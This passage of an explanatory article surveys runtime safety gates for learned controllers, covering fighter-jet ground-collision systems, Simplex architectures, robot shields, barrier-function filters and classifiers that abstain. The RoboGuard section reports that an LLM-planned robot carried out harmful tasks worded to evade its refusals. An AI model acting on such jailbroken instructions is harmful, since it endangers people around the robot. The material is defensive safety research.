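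The system uses the implicit approach. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5g, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a buffer. Only when the path no longer clears the terrain does the system take control from the pilot and carry out the manoeuvre, and it returns control as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the ground. A fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify in advance than one calculated for each emergency, and it takes less computing power. Pilots also liked it because it matched their training.

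The designers were especially concerned about needless interventions. They ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". This order makes sense because pilots could switch the system off, and would then lose its protection altogether. In a psychological study during its development, one pilot said that a single false fly-up, a climb away from ground that posed no threat, would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where false alarms do little harm because people can nearly always take the stairs.

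In 1995, researchers studied when pilots would find an intervention needless. They had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The researchers measured the time available, which is how much longer the pilot could have waited before a recovery would barely have scraped the ground, and settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a system that steps in with less time to spare does not interrupt anything the pilot meant to do. In the example above, where the aircraft sinks at 100 m/s, the system would start the recovery between 450 and 300 m.

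Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection but fewer interruptions.

The "do no harm" rules turn off the automatic recovery in conditions such as refuelling in the air, flying too slowly or a failure in any equipment the system relies on. Otherwise a faulty navigation unit could cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Turning the system off is reasonable when a trained pilot is flying. If a learned model were flying an aircraft with nobody on board, the same rules would leave the model unchecked, so the designers would need another fallback.

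Missed collisions also matter less when a pilot is flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted the system more because they knew it was 98 percent reliable. That is far from the one-in-a-billion standard, but a pilot who normally avoids the ground is no worse off when the system fails to act than they would be without it. An unproven model that relied on the gate to avoid the ground would need a much more reliable gate.

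Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to Tal Galaor, head of the Israeli arm of Lockheed Martin, which co-developed the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). These figures leave out needless interventions and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they cannot be used to work out how often the system is right.

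Israel is about to install Auto GCAS on its own F-16s. After one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan pressed the US Air Force to speed up installation on its jets, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The United States released new flight software for testing in July. The US Navy plans to fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

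### Learned agents at the controls

Learned agents have flown the X-62A VISTA, a one-of-a-kind F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified for experiments. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, says the flights proved that an AI agent could pilot a fighter jet by itself in a dogfight. Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that in May 2024 an AI-controlled F-16 carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a crewed jet.

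In later tests, in April 2026, the X-62A's AI agents used an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). These flights belonged to one of two test programmes that month in which the aircraft followed AI commands within limits set by its users (Bennet, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*).

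In a programme called VENOM, DARPA and the Air Force have also converted a group of standard F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot in the cockpit acts as both gate and fallback, because they monitor the agent and can switch between human and AI control at any time.

A person reacts more slowly than a computer. If a pilot takes two seconds to notice a problem and respond, the aircraft in the worked example needs 450 m instead of 300 m. Test flights can allow for this by staying high, but an agent that practises low flying leaves its pilot much less time. DARPA did not report in its announcement how often pilots took back control. The flights are good evidence that an agent can fly the aircraft, but without that number readers can infer little about how often it needs a pilot to take over.

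AI systems now routinely fly fighters in mock dogfights within visual range, and longer-range combat is next, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. DARPA expects the research to lead to teams of uncrewed aircraft commanded by human pilots. Those aircraft will have nobody on board to hand control to the backup, so the handover will need to be automatic.

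### Checking the backup during flight

The original Simplex design needs a baseline controller that engineers have proved safe, and for complicated aircraft there may not be one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking the backup's plans during flight. Neither controller needs a proof, and both can be neural networks. At each step, the system works as follows:

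1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with that command and then tries to bring the aircraft to safety.
3. The decision module, which is the gate, simulates the whole plan.
4. If the plan stays safe and ends in a state that will remain safe indefinitely, the module stores it in place of the old plan.
5. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
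6. The aircraft carries out the next command in the stored plan.

The safety proof assumes that the system starts with a safe plan, such as one in which all the aircraft fly in circles that do not cross. The decision module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, so the system always has one to follow. If the backup controller is poor, the module rejects more of its plans, which makes the system less useful but not unsafe. The proof also requires the module to judge plans correctly, which depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

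Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle, and the advanced controller sent each one to the opposite side, so they all flew towards the centre at 807 feet per second. The backup used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Engineers had compressed the system's table of hundreds of gigabytes into these networks, losing some accuracy. The networks were designed for two aircraft but had to handle up to 15 in these tests. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet.

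| Aircraft | Diameter of the circle | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone let them come closer than even 500 feet, the usual limit for a near collision. With four, the networks kept them all safe but sent them on long detours. Black-Box Simplex intervened less because it let the aircraft pass much closer together. With 15, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

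A margin of half a foot is safe only if the simulation is right. In these tests, the module predicted flight with the same model that stood in for the real aircraft, so its predictions had no modelling errors. The simulation could also be too slow. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, but if one processor had to simulate all 15, it would run less than four times faster than real time. The aircraft chose a new strategy every two seconds, which would leave time to simulate only about seven seconds of flight, whereas crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. More processors would help. An unfinished check is not dangerous, because the aircraft then follow the stored plan, but they would do so more often if the simulation were too slow.

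Mehmood and colleagues did allow for uncertainty in a simpler simulation of robots moving on a flat surface. Given errors in the sensor readings, the module took about 1.5 milliseconds to calculate every position that seven robots might reach. Random disturbances to their movement raised this to about 2 milliseconds, still well within the 0.3 seconds between steps. In a separate test without such errors, 12 robots crossed a circle. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the 1.7 minimum.

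### Replacing the model without repeating the safety argument

Developers retrain learned models often, and repeating a full safety analysis each time would be slow and expensive. Simplex seems to avoid this, because the proof covers only the gate and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues say engineers can change the advanced controller without repeating the verification. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which this holds when the gate cannot observe the system's state exactly.

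They start with a common practice that breaks the promise. A gate tests each proposed action separately and wrongly admits a dangerous one 5 percent of the time. The model may try again after a rejection. If every proposal is dangerous and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)*ᵏ*,

which is 40 percent for 10 proposals and 92 percent for 50. The model does not have to be hostile for this to happen. It only has to keep trying, as many planning programs do. If the test makes the same error on every proposal, retrying adds no risk, but a designer cannot count on that. A new model that retries more often can therefore make the system less safe even though the gate has not changed.

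Wan and colleagues give three conditions that together prevent this:

- The gate works out the whole set of permitted actions for the present situation, and the probability that this set contains any unsafe action is small. An action counts as safe only if it also leaves the fallback able to take over. Retrying then gains nothing, because the model can only choose from the same set.
- The model has no other route to the actuator and no influence that could loosen the limits. A rule that skips the check when the model reports high confidence would break this condition, because a faulty model could always report high confidence.
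- Engineers have shown in advance that permitted actions and the fallback keep the system safe, apart from a small remaining risk *η* that holds for every possible model.

If *ᾱ*ₜ is the largest probability that the set at step *t* contains an unsafe action, the probability of a safety violation over the whole period is at most

∑*ᾱ*ₜ + *η*.

This bound does not depend on the model, so it holds even if someone swaps in a hostile model mid-flight. A worse model does its task less well and triggers the fallback more often.

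The gate has to be extremely reliable for the bound to be useful. With one decision per second, keeping the sum below 10⁻⁹ per hour requires an *ᾱ*ₜ of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, the same figure that a model acting alone would have to meet. But engineers can prove properties of a gate. If it calculates the permitted set by a fixed rule with no random element, the calculation adds no risk of its own, and the remaining risk is that the gate is using an incorrect estimate of the aircraft's state.

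To limit that risk, the gate should permit only actions that are safe in every state consistent with its readings. If the altimeter may be wrong by up to 30 m, the gate in the worked example has to switch at an indicated height of 330 m. The more measurements the gate uses, the more likely it is that at least one falls outside its stated range. If each of 13 independent readings has a 95 percent chance of lying within its range, the chance that all of them do is only about 51 percent.

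Some uncertainty cannot be removed this way. Suppose an altimeter has frozen, and an aircraft sinking at 100 m/s may be at either 1,000 m or 350 m. The backup can still save it at either height. Continuing the descent for another second is safe at the greater height but fatal at the lower one, because it leaves only 250 m for a recovery that needs 300 m. Wan and colleagues prove that

*ᾱ* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1,

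where *ᾱ* now limits the risk of permitting an unsafe action in the dangerous state, *β* is the probability of refusing a safe action in the harmless state, and *δ* measures how well the readings distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With a frozen altimeter and no other clue to height, *δ* is 0. A gate that permits the fatal descent no more than 1 percent of the time must then refuse the harmless one at least 99 percent of the time. The designers can rule out one of the states in advance, choose an action that is safe in both, or hand over to the fallback. A better model would not help.

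These results are mathematical, and Wan and colleagues report no experiments. Their third condition may be the hardest to meet in practice. Suppose a backup fails once in every 10,000 takeovers. A model that needs the backup once every 1,000 hours would then have one accident every 10 million hours, but a replacement that needs it every hour would have one every 10,000 hours, even with the same gate and backup. The safety argument still holds after the change only if *η* already allowed for a model that triggers the backup constantly. Hobbs and colleagues likewise write that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the advanced controller and cannot entirely replace that confidence. It would be sensible to count how often a new model triggers the backup before trusting the model in flight.

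### When runtime assurance is unsuitable

Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller can do the job on its own, when ordinary simulation and testing give enough confidence, or when engineers can verify the advanced controller exhaustively. They also think it may be a needless complication for a system whose failure would endanger neither safety nor its mission.

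The gate and the backup used in runtime assurance add hardware and software that can fail, require more evidence for certification and give attackers more to aim at. Runtime assurance may still be justified when a failure would be serious, only a complex controller or neural network can do the job, and no amount of testing or analysis can certify that controller by itself.

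## Robots: correcting an unsafe command instead of rejecting it

The gates on aircraft mostly let either the advanced controller or a separate backup fly. This suits a jet that rarely needs rescuing. A robot arm on a crowded table is always close to something it must not touch, and it would get little done if a backup took over every time it got close. Its gate can check every command and change the unsafe ones as little as possible. If the arm is about to swing into a cup, the gate slows the movement or redirects it around the cup, and the arm continues its task.

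Engineers usually call such a gate a shield when the robot chooses from a short list of actions. They call it a safety filter when the robot's commands vary continuously, as speeds do, and often build it from a control barrier function.

### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a rule and a rough model of the surroundings. In one example, a learning program opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save heating energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

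They write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G means "always" and X means "at the next step", which here is one second later. The limits on the water level are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). Part of the valve rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

which means that whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that.

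The model of the surroundings covers only what matters for safety. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The model leaves out how energy use depends on the water level, because the program can learn that by itself.

A computer then treats the problem as a game between the shield, which sets the valves, and the surroundings, which can produce any flows that the model allows. The winning region is the set of states from which the shield can keep the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do. It serves the same purpose as the set of recoverable states for an aircraft.

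The game for the tank has 602 states, and its solution gives limits that are not written in the rule. The valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, it must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and bring a tank at 94 to the forbidden 100. When the tank is nearly empty, the valve must stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

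A preemptive shield gives the program a list of safe actions before it chooses, while a post-posed shield lets the program choose and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. Koenighofer et al. (2024) call these pre-shielding and post-shielding in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Replacement also works with a finished model that cannot accept a list of safe actions. If the program ranks several actions, the shield can pick the highest-ranked safe one, which preserves more of the program's intended behavior.

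Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields only in small simulated worlds. Computing a shield took 2 seconds for a robot on a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs, 0.6 seconds for a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, and 2 seconds for a car driving around a block. The car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the program scored about as well as it did without the shield.

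These shields depend on a manageable number of states. If each of a robot arm's seven joints could be in 100 positions, the arm would have 10¹⁴ possible postures, without counting its speed.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the list of states with a formula. It assigns a number *h(x)* to each state *x* of the robot, and the safe set contains every state with *h(x)* ≥ 0. A robot that starts in the safe set stays there if every command satisfies

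d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes and *α* is a positive constant. Far from the limit, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Close to the limit it may fall only slowly, and at *h* = 0 it may not fall at all. A robot that starts with *h*₀ still has at least *h*₀e^(−*αt*) after *t* seconds, which never reaches zero.

The filter picks the command *u* that minimises

‖*u* − *u*model‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

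where *u*model is the model's command. If that command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

Suppose a robot's distance from a wall, *h*, is 2 m, and *α* is 0.5 per second. When the robot approaches at speed *v*, *h* falls at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ 0.5 × 2 = 1 m/s. The filter cuts a commanded 3 m/s to 1 m/s and leaves a command of 0.8 m/s unchanged. If the model keeps commanding 3 m/s, the robot slows as it gets nearer, reaching 0.5 m/s at a distance of 1 m, and after four seconds it is still 27 cm from the wall. The filter doesn't change any sideways part of the command, because moving along the wall doesn't bring the robot closer to it.

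The constant *α* sets how early the filter intervenes. With *α* = 2, the robot could keep its 3 m/s until it was 1.5 m from the wall. The filter would make fewer needless interventions, but the robot would have to brake much harder.

### Trials on physical robots

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, put a gate called RoboGuard on a wheeled Jackal robot whose plans came from the language model GPT-4o. RoboGuard is similar to a shield, but it writes its detailed rules while the robot is operating. A second language model, which is never given the user's request, uses the robot's current map to turn a few general rules, such as not harming anyone, into temporal logic for that particular place. An ordinary program then checks the plan against these rules and replaces it if it breaks them.

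The researchers gave the robot 35 harmful tasks, worded to get around the planner's own refusals. The robot carried out all 35 without RoboGuard and none with it. It completed all ten harmless tasks with or without RoboGuard. Each check used one query of about 4,330 tokens (pieces of words). The researchers did not measure how many seconds a check took.

By the 3/*n* rule, no failures in 35 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9 percent, and the trials were only five rewordings each of seven tasks. In a larger set of simulated tests, 2.3 percent of the harmful plans got through, or 5.2 percent when the attacker could see RoboGuard's inner workings. The failures came from the language model that writes the rules, which had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon.

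For robot arms, two groups have added barrier filters to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the gripper away from the one obstacle that seems most dangerous. Its filter takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, about a forty-seventh of the time the model needs. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding.

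Wilkinson and colleagues tested their filter on a physical Franka arm that had to put a banana in a bowl. The model was trained on 430 demonstrations on a table without obstacles. On a cluttered table, it finished the task but hit several objects. With the filter, it finished without touching any. In another run, it completed the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The filter ran 150 times a second, and a full update, including the map of the surroundings, took about 8.5 milliseconds.

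Those runs were demonstrations, and neither group counted collisions on the physical arm. Wilkinson and colleagues counted collisions in simulation, over 1,600 episodes for each method.

| | Episodes without a collision | Task completed | Task completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Filter around the gripper (Hu and colleagues) | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
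| Filter around the whole arm (Wilkinson and colleagues) | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Both filters helped the arm finish its tasks, partly because an arm that knocks things over often blocks its own way. The arm had a third as many collisions with the whole-arm filter as with the gripper filter, but it completed no more tasks safely. On tasks that varied the object to pick up, the whole-arm filter lowered the completion rate from 49.5 to 39.0 percent.

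Filters can reduce performance far more than that. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) studies diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations and generate movements by gradually refining random noise. In simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, a barrier filter reduced the success rate from 91 to 4 percent. Each correction was the smallest possible at that instant, but the corrections pushed the arm into positions that no demonstration had covered, where the policy no longer generated suitable movements.

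Their alternative keeps the arm on the path the policy planned and only slows or stops it, checking 1,000 times a second that the arm can still stop in time. This brought simulated success back up to 72 percent. On a physical arm, the team tried it on sorting blocks next to a person, taking blocks from a moving hand and feeding someone with a fork. It beat path-changing filters by 37 percent in task success. For the handover and the feeding, which require contact, the filter allowed touch as long as the arm's kinetic energy stayed below thresholds for pain and injury.

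### When the model of the robot is wrong

A barrier filter's guarantee depends on equations that model the system, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds if the real system departs from them significantly. The wall example assumed that the robot can change speed instantly. With *α* = 2, a robot 1.5 m from the wall moving at 3 m/s has to brake at 6 m/s². If it can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 2.25 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s even though the filter approved every command.

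In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in a simulation of an object with limited acceleration. A filter that ignored the limit kept 99.95 percent of runs safe with *α* = 0.5 and none with *α* = 3.

Engineers can build the brakes into the formula. If *d* is the distance to the wall and *b* the strongest braking available, they can use

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*,

which is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Full braking then keeps *h* constant, so at least one permitted command always exists. But *b* is itself an assumption, and it is wrong on a wet floor.

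A wider margin can cover errors of this kind if engineers have some idea of their size. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot walked along a slippery, sideways-sloping ramp. It consistently slid out of the permitted strip, both with no filter and with a filter that assumed no disturbance. A filter that allowed for random disturbances kept it inside in four out of five runs.

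In *ORN-CBF* (2025), a small ground robot used a barrier function, *h*, that a neural network had learned from synthetic data. Sensor noise and model errors sometimes pushed *h* just below zero. The guarantee did not apply then, and only a small buffer zone around the obstacles prevented a collision. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the robot still completed all ten random obstacle courses with the filter, while the best planner without one completed seven.

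A safety margin doesn't help if the robot's sensors miss the obstacle. Hu and colleagues trace most of their remaining collisions to perception errors, such as picking out the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size.

### When no command is permitted

Two reasonable limits can contradict each other. Suppose the robot is 1 m from the wall, again with *α* = 0.5, so it may move forward at up to 0.5 m/s. A trolley is 1 m behind it and approaching at 1.5 m/s. To meet the same condition for the trolley, the robot must move forward at 1 m/s or faster. No speed meets both limits, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a fast-moving obstacle would require the arm to exceed its speed limit.

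The emergency-stop formula guarantees a permitted command when the obstacle is a wall, but not when it is a trolley that the robot does not control. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand what the robot does when no command is permitted. One option is to switch to a backup, as an aircraft does. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter searches for the nearest safe action for a fixed number of steps and switches to a learned fallback if it finds none.

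Zhang and colleagues instead look for the least harmful action. Their filter learns to minimise

‖*a* − *a*model‖² + *λ* max(0, *Q(s, a)* + *δ*).

*Q(s, a)* is the predicted worst harm if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts to limit the damage as much as possible. It is above zero if the robot will break a safety limit. *δ* is a margin, and *λ* is a large number that makes predicted harm count for more than staying close to the model's command. If safe actions exist, the filter picks one close to the model's command. If none exist, the same formula favours the action with the least predicted harm. The predicted harm from an exact solution would be within *D*²/*λ* of the minimum, where *D* is the largest possible difference between two actions.

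One test used a simulated humanoid robot that was pushed near an area reserved for people. The robot stayed out of the area in 21.5 percent of runs without the filter and 85.5 percent with it. Its score for walking well fell by about a third with the filter, because it sometimes gave up its balance to fall away from the area. In a gentler task without pushes, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 80.4 to 99.95 percent, and the robot kept 97 percent of its score.

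A physical Unitree G1 humanoid behaved the same way next to boxes that stood in for a person. It recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. The team did not collect statistics on the physical robot. Because *Q* is a learned estimate, the method does not guarantee safety. In the simulation with limited acceleration, cutting the weight *λ* to a quarter of its value reduced the share of safe runs from 100 to 0.01 percent.

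### Robots that get stuck

A robot that heads straight for a pillar slows down and nearly stops in front of it, because the permitted command closest to "straight ahead" is "straight ahead, more slowly", even though going around would be safe. Wilkinson and colleagues saw robot arms fail this way when the model kept reaching for something the filter would not let it touch, or when only a longer detour would have worked. Stopping along the planned path, as Römer and colleagues do, works well when the obstacle is a person who will move on, but it doesn't get the robot past a pillar.

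A filter can also take the robot's goal into account. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 robot had to cross a 25 cm gap using a policy designed only for walking. In 1,000 simulated attempts, a filter that only avoided harm rarely got the robot across. A filter that also kept a safe crossing and landing possible succeeded far more often, and a physical Go2 made the jump too. But this kind of filter depends on the robot's goal, so engineers cannot check it once and reuse it for every task.

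### Policies that depend on the filter

If a filter corrects a policy's mistakes during training, the policy may never learn to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that when a policy earns the normal reward for an unsafe choice that the filter replaced, training does not discourage that choice. Penalties discourage unsafe choices but may not eliminate them, so the filter has to stay on after training.

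Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, reply that depending on the filter is harmless as long as it stays on. This is true of a perfect filter, but an imperfect one will let through a larger number of dangerous commands if the policy proposes them more often.

To reduce the dependence, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to ‖*u*model − *u*safe‖², the squared size of the filter's correction. This also reduces chattering, in which a policy keeps pushing against a limit and the filter keeps correcting it. On a small Crazyflie drone, a policy trained without the filter followed its course badly once the filter was on. One trained with the filter and the penalty flew more smoothly and followed the course better.

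Leaving the filter out of training can also reduce performance. In a simulated driving task, Zhang and colleagues' policy scored 19.2 when trained with the filter and 9.0 when the filter was added only after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter need not reduce performance in the long run, provided that the filter prevents every violation and restricts the policy no more than necessary, conditions that real filters only approximate.

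Some researchers want to remove the filter after training, because noisy estimates of a robot's position make filters hard to run on real hardware. *CBF-RL* (2025) trained a humanoid with a barrier filter and a matching reward, and compared versions that kept the filter with versions that dropped it. A policy trained this way may well be safer than one that was not, but once the filter is removed, nothing outside the model checks its commands.

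## Classifiers that may decline to answer

A safety filter can slow a robot arm because there are speeds between the one the model proposed and zero. Many models whose mistakes do serious harm are classifiers, which have no such intermediate outputs. They give each input one label from a fixed list, such as "track clear" or "track blocked", or "benign" or "malignant". A gate cannot tell a wrong "track clear" from a right one by the label alone, because both are permitted outputs and neither has a size to compare with a limit.

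The gate can still withhold the label, passing it on only when there is good reason to trust it. The main difficulty is determining which labels to trust. When the gate withholds a label, it triggers a fallback in the surrounding system, such as slowing the train until a second sensor confirms that the track is clear, or having a doctor read the scan. Google's cooling system similarly discarded actions in which it had low confidence.

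### Chow's rule

A classifier usually gives each label a probability. In work on machines that read printed characters, published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should refuse to name a character. Let *w* be the cost of a wrong answer, *r* the cost of a referral and *p* the probability of the most likely label. Accepting the label costs *w*(1 − *p*) on average, and referring the case costs *r*. The gate should therefore accept only if

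*w*(1 − *p*) ≤ *r*, or equivalently *p* ≥ 1 − *r*/*w*.

If a wrong answer carries a loss of 100 and a referral a loss of 5, the classifier's label should be accepted only when its probability of being correct is at least 0.95. At a probability of 0.97, accepting the label gives an average loss of 3, which is less than the loss from a referral. At 0.90 the average loss is 10, so the case should go to a person even though the label is probably right.

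Different errors usually cause different losses. Suppose that calling a blocked track clear has a loss of 1,000, calling a clear track blocked has a loss of 20 (for an unnecessary stop), and a referral still has a loss of 5. The gate should accept "clear" only if the probability of a blocked track is at most 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent. It can accept "blocked" if the probability of a clear track is at most 5/20, or 25 percent. It sends all other cases to the fallback.

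### When the stated probabilities are too high

Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that labels with a stated probability of 0.96 are right 96 percent of the time. Suppose a wrong label costs 100 and a referral costs 5. The gate accepts 1,000 cases with a stated probability of 0.96, because the expected cost of each is only 4. If only 850 of the labels are right, the errors cost 15,000 in total, whereas referring every case would have cost 5,000.

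Engineers can correct a classifier's probabilities by checking them against labelled cases kept out of training, for example lowering 0.96 to 0.85. But the correction may be wrong for inputs unlike those cases. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues warn that classifiers can be highly confident when they are wrong, and cite earlier work showing that a common type of neural network is almost always highly confident on inputs far from its training data.

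With two labels, the probability of the higher-scoring one is typically 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)), where *g* is the gap between their scores. Far from the training data, these networks' scores change linearly, so the gap usually keeps growing as the input moves further away. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995, although the label is no more likely to be right.

### Conformal prediction

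Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that does not depend on the stated probabilities being correct. It produces a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95 percent. A simple version has four steps:

1. Engineers set aside *n* labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. They score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a high score means the model did badly.
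3. They sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*), rounded up, as the threshold. Here *a* is the share of misses they will tolerate.
4. For a new case, the set includes every label whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

With 99 cases and *a* = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A scan with probabilities of 0.90 for benign and 0.10 for malignant gets only the label "benign", so the system can act on it. A scan with 0.65 for benign and 0.35 for malignant gets both labels, so it goes to a doctor.

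The guarantee holds because a new case that resembles the 99 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking of scores. Its score therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 95. A poor model still meets the guarantee but produces larger sets. The argument fails when new cases no longer resemble the old ones, for example because a hospital buys a different scanner or starts to admit different patients.

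Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases, so the error rate can be higher among the cases the system decides alone. Suppose the method misses the right label in 50 of 1,000 scans, or 5 percent. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so all 50 misses are among the other scans. If 400 scans get both labels, the error rate among the remaining 600, on which the system acts without a doctor, is 8.3 percent.

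A high overall success rate can also hide failures on rare conditions. If 2 percent of scans are malignant, a method that always answered "benign" would be right 98 percent of the time and miss every cancer. Engineers can set a separate threshold for each label, but a 95 percent guarantee for cancers then requires at least 19 malignant cases. With exactly 19, the threshold is the worst score among them, so the prediction sets tend to be large.

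Gauthier, a researcher at the French institute Inria, notes that standard conformal prediction can produce sets too large to act on. His group's methods instead start from a practical limit, such as the largest set a user can handle, and calculate the best guarantee available within it. Designers can then see what they are giving up, but they still have to decide whether the guarantee is good enough.

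### Fail-controlled classifiers

Researchers at the University of Florence and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim treat withholding an answer as a property of the whole component. Their fail-controlled classifier can give a right answer, a wrong answer or none. The goal is for it to withhold answers that would be wrong, because the rest of the system can detect a missing answer but not a wrong one.

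Railway equipment already works this way. Its components exchange messages at regular intervals, and if a component's messages stop for several cycles, the system treats it as faulty. For a misread road sign, Zoppi and colleagues suggest that a car could consult GPS data or alert the driver.

Checks can be placed at several points. An input check looks for unusual data before the model's answer is accepted. An output check examines the probabilities the model reports. A safety wrapper can combine both and, if it has access, also examine the model's inner workings. A watchdog timer withholds an answer that arrives unusually early or late, but it catches only a few kinds of fault.

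The researchers tested the first three on records of network attacks (CICIDS18), failures in a metro system (MetroPT) and software errors (ARANCINO). To simulate unexpected problems, they removed some kinds of attack or failure from the training data but left them in the test data, where these made up 8 to 20 percent of cases. They set the output check's threshold to withhold roughly 15 percent of answers, and the wrapper withheld an answer if either check rejected it.

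The table gives results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The first figure in each cell is the share of wrong answers the check caught, and the second is the share of right answers lost, calculated from the published results.

| Check | Network attacks | Metro failures | Software errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (decision tree) | 81% caught, 15.0% lost | 99% caught, 0.1% lost | 60% caught, 4.4% lost |
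| Output | 68% caught, 1.5% lost | 9% caught, 3.1% lost | 28% caught, 8.9% lost |
| Wrapper with both | 82% caught, 16.4% lost | 99% caught, 3.2% lost | 74% caught, 12.5% lost |

On the metro data, the input check was close to ideal. The unseen oil leak made up 12 percent of the test data and the model was wrong 12.6 percent of the time, so most of its errors probably came from the leak. The output check missed most of these errors because the model assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers. On the network data, the output check withheld far fewer correct answers than the input check did.

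A fixed probability threshold did worse. On the network data, a threshold of 0.8 lowered the random forest's error rate only from 12.33 to 12.31 percent, because the model's probabilities were almost never below 0.8. For logistic regression, a simpler model, the same threshold cut the error rate from 24.5 to 1.7 percent but withheld 62 percent of answers. A threshold therefore has to suit the model, and engineers should recheck it whenever they replace the model.

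### How many referrals an avoided error is worth

Chow's costs give a way to choose between these checks. Out of 1,000 network cases, the random forest alone gets about 123 wrong. With the output check, the gate withholds 97 answers and lets 39 wrong ones through. With the wrapper, the gate withholds 245 answers, 144 of which would have been right, and lets about 23 wrong ones through.

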